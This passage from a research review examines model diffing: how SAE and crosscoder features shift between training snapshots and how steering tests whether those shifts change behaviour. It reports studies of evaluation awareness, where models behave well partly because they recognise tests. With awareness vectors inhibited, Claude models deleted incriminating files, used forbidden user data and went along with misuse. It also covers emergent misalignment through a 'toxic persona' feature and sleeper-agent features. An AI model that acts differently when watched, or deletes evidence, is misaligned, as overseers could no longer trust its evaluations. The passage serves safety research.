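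The method finds the features it should, but it also returns many that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues call it sensitive but not specific, and present the work as preliminary. They add that an entire representation could rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in how the model works. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which outsiders rarely have.

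A more important limit here is that cosine similarity measures how far a decoder vector rotates, so it would miss a colon feature that only became more active, as correlation would. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which applies the method to language models that learn to handle images, notes that a researcher can also compare each feature's activations on a fixed dataset. That would detect a rise in activation, but the SAE's encoder also changes between stages, so part of the rise could come from the SAE rather than the model.

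### Format features under reinforcement learning

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on when format features rise, in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO for 600 steps and kept 13 snapshots, including the starting model. They then trained one SAE with 12,288 features on activations from layer 27 of 28, pooled across all the snapshots. The reward required the answer to be correct and to appear in a particular format, either inside answer tags or in a box.

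The features that rose most responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of mathematical notation, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps. Those that fell most responded to the things and units in a problem and to connecting text. About 86% of the total rise came in the first 50 training steps. Du and colleagues conclude that the model learned the output format quickly, while smaller improvements in reasoning built up more slowly. In models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, most of the top-rising features also responded to layout.

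The answers changed in the same way. The share with a valid wrapper rose from 9% to 53%, while accuracy ignoring format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Over another 2,000 steps of training at a constant learning rate, that accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

The timing and the reward both suggest that the wrapper requirement caused the shift, but the study has no run with a reward that ignores format. The researchers tried other training algorithms with the same reward, so those runs can't show what the reward contributed. Many rising features correlated strongly with the reward, at up to 0.93, but in a run where reward climbs steadily, any feature that also climbs steadily will correlate with it, whatever the cause.

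The choice of algorithm affected the lists. Du and colleagues compared the top features under GRPO with those under REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, by dividing the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists. The ratio was 0.61 for features that fell and 0.28 for features that rose, which for two lists of ten would mean about eight and four shared features, respectively. A published list of risen features might therefore look quite different if the developer had used another algorithm, though both lists would probably include many layout features.

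Several details call for caution:

- The SAE left about 52% of the variance unexplained at the start and 54% at the end, so the dictionary missed more than half of what it was reading.
- The average number of active features stayed at 32, but the SAE always keeps exactly 32, so this says nothing about how well it fitted.
- The researchers measured the rises on the last token of the prompt but interpreted the features from the tokens the model wrote. A feature for paragraph breaks might respond to something else at the end of a prompt.
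- One table gives the largest change at layer 27 as 0.060, while another gives a rise of 0.47 for a single feature at that layer. The direction of the changes is more trustworthy than their size.

The division between format and content is also rough. For example, the feature for arithmetic operators is among those that rose most, and a plus sign is part of both the calculation and its layout.

### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

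Du and colleagues studied only reinforcement learning. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues compared it with supervised fine-tuning, starting from the same models and using the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, and repeated the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The supervised models learned to imitate a larger model's full solutions, while the reinforcement learning models were rewarded only for a correct final answer.

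Shi and colleagues saved five snapshots of each run and trained a separate crosscoder to compare each snapshot with the original model. For each snapshot, they used the lengths of the decoder vectors to list the 50 features most specific to the trained model. Under supervised fine-tuning, many of the same features stayed on the list from early on. Under reinforcement learning, lists from consecutive snapshots shared almost no features until near the end. They infer that supervised fine-tuning quickly settles on a set of specialised features, while reinforcement learning keeps changing which features matter most.

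The second pattern could also be noise. Reinforcement learning produced few features that were strongly specific to the trained model, but the list always has 50 entries. If only five features were strongly specific, the other 45 would rank barely above thousands of others, and tiny fluctuations would reshuffle them at every snapshot. Training two crosscoders on the *same* snapshot with different seeds would show how much reshuffling to expect from noise.

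Comparing the lists also requires matching features across separately trained crosscoders, and Shi and colleagues don't explain how they matched the five used for each run. Supervised fine-tuning also used a learning rate 50 times higher than reinforcement learning did (0.00005 versus 0.000001), so faster and larger changes under supervised fine-tuning would be unsurprising.

A second analysis avoids the matching problem. The researchers trained one crosscoder on three Qwen models together (the original, the supervised and the reinforcement learning versions) and calculated each model's share of every feature:

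share of model m = ‖d_i^m‖ / (sum of the feature's three decoder lengths)

Many features belonged mostly to the supervised model, and far fewer belonged mostly to the reinforcement learning model. This supports the claim that supervised fine-tuning changed more, at least at these learning rates. However, the comparison covers only finished models, so it can't confirm the reordering.

The continual reordering could be consistent with Du and colleagues' finding that most of the rise came early, despite the apparent conflict. A few format features might rise quickly and by a large amount while many smaller changes continue. We can't tell from these studies whether this happens, because Shi and colleagues did not sort their features into format and content.

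*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) suggests a cleaner design. It applies one frozen SAE throughout reinforcement learning, which avoids having to match dictionaries, and compares runs on problems of different difficulty. Sorting the features in such a study by form and meaning would show which problems raise format features.

### Supervised fine-tuning layer by layer

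*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* includes a category for format. It fine-tuned four copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, each on one task, and measured three of the model's 26 layers with SAEs trained on the unmodified model. Three of the copies trained on 2,000 examples, and the fourth, which learned to call software tools, trained on only 50.

The activation vectors hardly changed direction, with a cosine similarity to the originals of at least 0.96. The feature activations changed much more, especially in the deepest layer measured, where their similarity fell as low as 0.557. The paper treats this as a real shift that is hard to see in the raw activations, though some of the difference may come from threshold effects.

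On the three larger tasks, between 59% and 81% of the total fall in similarity at layer 22 happened in the first 400 examples. This early drop agrees with Shi and colleagues' account of supervised fine-tuning. The result doesn't depend on matching features, because the same SAE was used to measure every snapshot.

To see what had changed, the paper took the main directions in which the activations had moved. It added each one to the original model's activations and recorded which features switched on or off most often. The "Structure" category, which covers bullet points, markdown and JSON, accounted for a minority of them:

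| Fine-tuning task | Structure features at layer 7 | Structure features at layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| School mathematics | 1 of 10 | 4 of 20 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 5 of 30 | 3 of 10 |
| Calling software tools | 0 of 10 | 7 of 50 |

That is 25 of 150, or 17%. Another 32 were in the "Code" category, which mixes programming syntax with technical topics. Counting all of those as form too would raise the share to 38%, still far less than in Anthropic's list for random chats. The measures differ, though, because a feature that switches on or off hasn't necessarily risen. The starting model could also already handle its chat format, so it may have had little left to learn about role markers.

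The totals in the table shouldn't be compared with one another, because they depend on the number of unusual directions. The paper examined the ten most affected features for each direction. The safety task had three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, which is why 30 features switched at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. The paper concludes from these totals that safety training disrupts early layers most, but they don't measure the amount of disruption.

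Code features switched even when the task had nothing to do with programming, which the paper attributes to fine-tuning in general. A control run could test this, for example by fine-tuning a fifth copy of the model on ordinary text for the same number of steps. The study had no such control and used a single seed, so it can't separate the effect of each task from the effect of a little more training on any data.

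## Testing whether the shift changes behaviour

A feature can rise without changing the model's behaviour. Three kinds of test, listed in the table from weakest to strongest, help determine whether a rise has changed behaviour.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Gives both snapshots the same prompts and compares their answers | Whether the feature had anything to do with the difference |
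| Prediction | Checks whether the feature is more active on the trials where a snapshot shows the behaviour | Whether the feature causes the behaviour or only accompanies it |
| Intervention | Adds or subtracts the feature's vector and checks whether the behaviour changes | Whether the rise between snapshots was large enough to have this effect |

An intervention needs a control, because adding a large enough vector in any direction disrupts a model. Suppose the activation vectors at a layer have a norm of about 100, and the researcher adds a vector of norm 40 at every token. The answers will probably change whatever the direction. The usual control repeats the experiment with the vectors of randomly chosen features, scaled to the same norm. If the random vectors change the behaviour just as much, the experiment gives no evidence that the effect is specific to the original feature.

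### Inhibiting evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic ran all three kinds of test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rankings had shown features for fake and fictional text rising on the misalignment tests, and the researchers wanted to know whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. They chose 14 vectors that might represent this awareness:

- the four features that stood out in the ranking, such as fake or suspicious content
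- six other SAE features, for things like fantasy, hypothetical situations and living in a simulation
- four directions from contrasting prompts, such as "fictional scenario" against "real scenario"

They then inhibited these vectors, which means steering in the opposite direction, at every token.

| Evaluation | Mentions of being tested, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions with a vector inhibited | Misaligned actions by Claude Sonnet 4 |
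|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | At most 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | At most a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | Not given |

On the honeypots, inhibiting any of the vectors made the model mention testing less often. Inhibiting some of them also led it to take misaligned actions, mostly on 1–5% of prompts. In one scenario, the model had been sharing company techniques with students, and a compliance scan was about to expose this. Without steering, it refused to delete the evidence, but it deleted the files when one of the contrast directions was inhibited. Ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones, reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misaligned actions.

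This is good evidence that the effect isn't just damage from steering, though the control has limits. Anthropic equalised the lengths of the SAE features but not the four contrast directions, so the random features are not a matched control for the deleted-files result. The counts are also small. A 1% rate on the honeypots is one prompt, and if inhibition raised the true rate of research sabotage to 2%, 50 prompts would still show no cases about 36% of the time. Eight or nine cases in 100 are much harder to attribute to chance.

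Anthropic also inhibited the vectors during automated audits, in which another model sets up a scenario over many turns and scores the result. Inhibiting the feature for fake or suspicious content increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The strongest effects in these audits were well outside the range for random features. In one audit, the model had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". It normally left the data out, but with the feature inhibited, it trained on the data and wrote that doing so violated the policy. Most of the increase came from the model going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing harmful goals of its own.

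### Whether the features predict behaviour

Steering shows what happens when a researcher forces a feature up or down. To see whether the features matter without steering, Anthropic sampled ten responses to each of the 100 honeypot prompts and checked whether activations differed between good and bad responses. The researchers used the earlier snapshot because the final one mentioned testing so often that too few trials without such mentions remained.

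The four features from the ranking modestly distinguished responses that mentioned testing from those that didn't. The feature activations were averaged over text that included the response, so they could have reflected what the model had already written. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the features predicted misaligned actions only weakly, though better than chance. Measuring the features on the prompts alone gave the same pattern, but weaker.

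The prompt-only result needs careful interpretation because all ten responses to a prompt follow the same text, and so share the same activations on it. Those activations can help explain why one prompt leads to more misbehaviour than another, but not why the model misbehaves in only some responses to the same prompt.

A feature can predict behaviour weakly and still have a clear effect when steered. A feature that is high on nearly every honeypot would explain little of the variation between them, even if removing it changed the outcome. But weak prediction is evidence against the idea that these features alone determine whether the model behaves well.

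### What the inhibition results support

Anthropic concludes that the rise in the fake-content feature is "likely partially responsible" for the fall in misaligned behaviour on such tests. The experiments support a slightly weaker claim, that reducing this feature can make the model behave worse. They don't show that its rise during training was large enough to reduce misaligned behaviour.

Suppose the feature's average activation rose from 2 to 3 and its decoder vector has length 1. If the researcher subtracts 10 along that direction, the intervention is ten times the size of the rise. A closer test would undo only the rise, token by token:

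x′ = x_B − (f_i(x_B) − f_i(x_A)) d_i

x_A and x_B are the activations of the earlier and later snapshots on the same text. The test is slower because both snapshots have to process the text that the later one generates. If misaligned actions appear after subtracting 10 but not after undoing the rise, the feature influences the behaviour, but its rise alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Anthropic acknowledges several other problems:

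- The vectors might mix awareness of testing with good behaviour itself, so that inhibiting them removes both. Anthropic thinks this is less likely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad conduct, but it can't rule it out.
- Steering may have damaged the model's reasoning. When the model deleted the incriminating files, it did so without the deliberation that usually precedes misaligned actions.
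- The researchers tuned the steering strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without garbled answers. They left out transcripts that a classifier marked as nonsensical.
- In the audits, less talk of testing went with more concerning behaviour, but the talk itself could be what restrains the model, instead of an underlying awareness.

The comparison with Sonnet 4 gives some idea of how much of the improvement awareness could explain. On the honeypots, the most effective vector raised the misaligned rate most of the way to Sonnet 4's 11%. On research sabotage, inhibition closed only a few points of a gap of more than 40. Anthropic also repeated the experiment on the earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, where inhibition caused more misaligned actions, in some cases more than Sonnet 4 took. The final model was harder to push into misbehaviour, which suggests that later training improved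 it in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

### Screening a thousand risen features

Anthropic chose its vectors by their apparent meaning, while *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used steering to select features. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice or insecure code, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions. They then narrowed down the features whose activations had risen by testing how steering with them changed the model's behaviour.

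| Step | Features left |
|---|---|
| All features in the SAE | 2.1 million |
| Largest average rise across nine misaligned models | 1,000 |
| Most misalignment when added to the original GPT-4o at one fixed strength | 40 |
| Most misalignment at a strength tuned to each feature | 10 |

The fixed strength was 0.4 times the typical length of an activation vector. For the last step, the researchers tried 15 strengths between 0.05 and 0.75 and used the highest one that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%.

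The paper numbers each feature by the size of its rise, so the numbers of the ten survivors are also their ranks: 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573. A top-ten list would have included only one of them, the "toxic persona" feature at rank 10, and a top 100 would have included four. The toxic persona feature had the strongest effect. It responds to quotes from morally questionable characters, and adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character.

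The size of a feature's rise was therefore useful for narrowing 2.1 million features to 1,000, but it didn't reliably show which of those 1,000 affected misalignment most. The nine features that rose most may still have had some effect on misalignment, since the paper only shows that ten others had more.

Picking the best ten of 1,000 features will always favour those that scored well by chance. The researchers also subtracted the ten from the misaligned models, which made the models less misaligned, so chance is a less likely explanation. The other features steered at the same strength are a rough control, because most of them caused less misalignment. But all 1,000 had risen during fine-tuning, so they can't replace a control that uses random directions.

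Two further tests strengthen the case for the toxic persona feature. Adding it led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce such different effects. Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o also made it better at predicting every incorrect-advice dataset and worse at predicting almost all of the correct ones. This gives a reason for the feature's rise, since training on bad advice rewards the model for being more like this character.

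The study also found that the toxic persona feature could become more active without a change in the main behavioural test score. The feature rose when only 5% of the training data was incorrect, whereas misalignment appeared at between 25% and 75%. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on its tasks, although that model scored 0% on the misalignment questions. An unchanged score on one test is therefore not enough to dismiss a shift. The model may behave differently on a test that wasn't run, or the feature may rise well before the behaviour appears.

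Vetter and colleagues followed the same plan with open models, adding candidate features to models fine-tuned on good advice and subtracting them from those fine-tuned on bad advice. They also allowed at most 10% incoherent answers, and within that limit they reported the steering strength that caused the most misalignment. Choosing the largest of several noisy results usually overstates the effect slightly, so it would be safer to choose the strength on some prompts and measure the effect on others. The strength for a random control feature should be chosen in the same way, so that the candidate doesn't get more chances to produce an effect.

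### A feature that rose while the behaviour looked lower

Anthropic reports in the Claude Opus 4.6 card that a feature for spiritual and metaphysical content rose significantly over post-training, across many kinds of transcript. However, Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5 on spiritual behaviour, such as praying or making pronouncements about the cosmos, in Anthropic's automated audits of roughly 2,400 conversations per model.

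The two results don't contradict each other, because they have different baselines. The feature comparison is between snapshots of Opus 4.6, while the audit compares the finished Opus 4.6 with the finished Opus 4.5. Suppose Opus 4.6 scores 0.5 on spiritual behaviour and Opus 4.5 scores 1.0. An early snapshot of Opus 4.6 could have scored 0.2, in which case the behaviour rose along with the feature, or 0.8, in which case the behaviour fell as the feature rose. Either case fits the published findings, and auditing the early snapshot would show which is right.

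The feature and the audit also measure different things. The audit counts unprompted prayers, mantras and spiritual proclamations, while the feature responds to spiritual content in general. A model that explains why a ghost story is implausible could activate the feature without producing anything the audit counts. This is at least possible, because the same card reports that features for scepticism about the supernatural rose on the sycophancy transcripts.

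This case shows the risk of inferring a model's behaviour from a feature's label, but it would be an overstatement to call it an example of a feature and a behaviour moving in opposite directions.

### "It's only formatting, so nothing changed"

Features that respond to form, such as colons and role markers, may affect more than the form of a model's output. Finding them at the top of a ranking therefore doesn't show that post-training changed nothing of substance. Assuming that they affect only form is most risky when assessing safety behaviour.

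*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (2025) proposes that models' safety decisions rely too heavily on information gathered in the fixed template between the user's request and the model's reply, and that this helps explain why simple attacks work. If so, changing the activations at a few template tokens could change whether the model refuses.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tracked seven refusal-linked features in Gemma 2's chat version while the model was partway through a harmful answer. The features, found with a transcoder (a relative of the SAE), barely activated over the harmful text. The researchers then inserted the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. The features spiked on those tokens, especially on the word that names the speaker and the line break after it, and the model switched from continuing the answer to refusing.

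The plot covers a single prompt, and a spike before a refusal doesn't prove that these seven features caused it. But intervening on the text by inserting the tokens changed the model's behaviour. Someone who saw only where the features fired might have labelled them "line break after the speaker's name" and investigated no further.

Two studies described earlier also support this. Galichin and colleagues changed how often Gemma refused by steering with features they had selected at the last template token, and Minder and colleagues found that activations at template tokens account for much of the difference between the chat model's answers and the base model's. All of this evidence concerns small open models, and most of it concerns tokens that come after the user's request. A rise at the colon in "Human:", which comes before the request, is less likely to affect refusal than a rise at the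 marker before the reply, although it could still affect how the model treats the text that follows.

Testing a format feature therefore means scoring the steered answers on more than their layout.

| Outcome | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Layout | Share of answers with headings, bullet points, tables or equations |
| Length | Number of tokens in each answer |
| Turn-taking | Whether the model stops after its reply or goes on to write the user's next message |
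| Refusal | Refusal rates on harmful requests and on harmless requests that sound similar |

Refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests need to be measured separately, because a feature that made the model refuse everything would look like a safety improvement in a test that used only harmful requests.

The choice of which tokens to steer also matters. The experiments on Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Vetter and colleagues' models all steered at every token. That makes sense for a feature that stays active through a long passage, such as one for sarcasm. But a feature for the colon in "Human:" fires once per turn, and adding it at every token of an answer creates a state that never occurs in normal use. It would be better to change the feature only at that colon and compare the effect with that of changing other features there by the same norm.

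### Amplifying the difference between outputs

Some behavioural differences are too rare to show up in a normal sample. Logit diff amplification, which Anthropic used to exaggerate how often Sonnet 4.5 mentions being tested, makes them easier to find. To see how strong the effect is, take a choice between two tokens. The earlier snapshot picks the unusual one 0.1% of the time and the later snapshot picks it 1% of the time. The amplified odds are

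later odds × (later odds / earlier odds)^α

The unusual token appears about 9% of the time with α = 1 and about half the time with α = 2. A researcher now needs a few dozen answers at most to see a few examples, rather than hundreds.

Amplification can also reveal differences nobody was looking for. When Anthropic applied it to other test sets, the most notable effect was that the model became blunter. When a user stated incorrect facts, it sometimes began by offering "a reality check". Anthropic thinks this comes from training against sycophancy, and that too much of this training could make a model rude.

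The amplified rates don't apply to any model people will use, so a researcher still has to check how often the later snapshot shows the behaviour without amplification. Because the method uses only the two sets of output scores, it can show that the snapshots differ but can't connect the difference to a feature.

### Asking a language model what changed

An even simpler check is to give a language model the answers from both snapshots and ask how they differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared this approach with the reader-model method, in which a separate model and its SAE process the answers. Their version of the simple approach has three steps:

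1. For each prompt, a language model lists the differences between the two answers.
2. A program groups similar differences into clusters.
3. A language model sums up each cluster as a hypothesis, such as "Model A uses more tables".

Both methods worked from answers to 1,000 real chat prompts. A judge then tested the hypotheses on another 500 prompts, using two scores. *Frequency* is the share of answer pairs in which the described behaviour appears at all. *Accuracy* is the share of those pairs in which the hypothesis identifies the right model. Separate scores matter when a change is rare but serious. In a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that the model gives harmful advice was 100% accurate but applied to only 3.4% of pairs.

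Across three pairs of models, the two methods had similar accuracy and frequency, and other language models rated their hypotheses about equally interesting. The simple method gave consistently more abstract descriptions. One pair was two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so this comparison was close to one between snapshots. The simple method found that the newer release "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method found more vertical bars and hyphens in table syntax. A direct count confirmed the change, with the share of answers containing tables rising from 0.7% to 13.9% and the share containing typeset equations rising from 5.2% to 11.1%.

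The vertical bars are comparable to the colon in "Human:". The SAE description was correct, but it covered only the characters, so the reader had to work out the behaviour. Some surface-level labels in feature rankings may likewise describe a change in punctuation when the model has changed more broadly in how it answers.

The simple method also showed that the Qwen model's average answer shrank from 496 tokens to 68 after fine-tuning, a change the SAE method missed. The SAE method was better at detecting details, such as the greater use of mathematical notation in the newer Gemini release. Kempf and colleagues suggest using SAEs for specific tokens and formatting, and language models for broader differences such as tone.

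Internal comparisons may still be necessary, because the SAE in this study was applied to the finished answers, so the study didn't test rankings of the snapshots' own features. Both methods also failed on a version of Gemma trained to assume the user is female. They detected real side effects, such as shorter and less detailed answers, but missed the assumption itself. The model never stated the assumption on these prompts, so no method that uses only the answers could have found it, though examining the activations might have revealed it.

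A developer with two snapshots can save effort by comparing their answers before running a steering test. If the colon feature has risen and the answers now contain twenty times as many tables, the developer has a behavioural change to explain. If the answers look the same, a steering test is still worthwhile, but only a positive result would be very informative.

### Why a null steering result is weak evidence

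If steering with the colon feature produces no visible change, the feature may not affect behaviour, or the experiment may have failed to detect an effect for any of several reasons.

The intervention may not have fully removed its target. Anthropic checked for this with Claude Opus 4.6, after steering the model to inhibit awareness of testing left misaligned actions near zero on research sabotage, framing someone for crimes, and blackmail. On the blackmail test, the researchers used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, to look for awareness that Opus 4.6 didn't put into its answer. Steering nearly eliminated spoken awareness but only reduced unspoken awareness, which remained fairly common. The good behaviour under steering therefore can't show how the model would act if it were unaware of being tested.

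The oracle's figures may overstate what remained. The researchers sampled 50 tokens per transcript and counted a transcript if the description of any one token suggested awareness. A false alarm rate of 2% per token would lead them to count 64% of transcripts even if the model had no such awareness.

A model may also represent the same thing with several similar features. In the sleeper-agent experiment by Bricken and colleagues, zeroing one feature didn't stop the trained behaviour, but zeroing a group of similar ones did. A null result from zeroing one feature is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the whole group.

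The steering strength is also hard to choose. Steering may be too weak to do anything, or so strong that it breaks the model before the effect of interest appears. Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 at a tenth of the typical activation length, about the highest strength possible before the model's answers became strange. The researcher should at least report results at several strengths and show that one of them changed something the feature ought to affect.

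The behaviour may be too rare for the test to detect. If steering raised the rate of misaligned actions from 0 to 6%, a test with 50 prompts would still produce none about 5% of the time. The effect can also depend on the texts. Inhibiting the same kinds of vector in Sonnet 4.5 caused misaligned actions on the honeypots but not on the financial crimes set, so a researcher who tested only financial crimes would have found no effect.

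The choice of vector also mattered in Opus 4.6. Anthropic inhibited four awareness vectors. Inhibiting the one that contrasts testing with conversation led to moderately more misaligned behaviour in the automated audits, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the system prompt. The other three vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects. The controls were well chosen because they came from pairs of sentences with a similar structure and no connection to alignment, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. If the researchers had tried only one of the three weaker vectors, they could easily have concluded that awareness of testing makes no difference to this model's behaviour.
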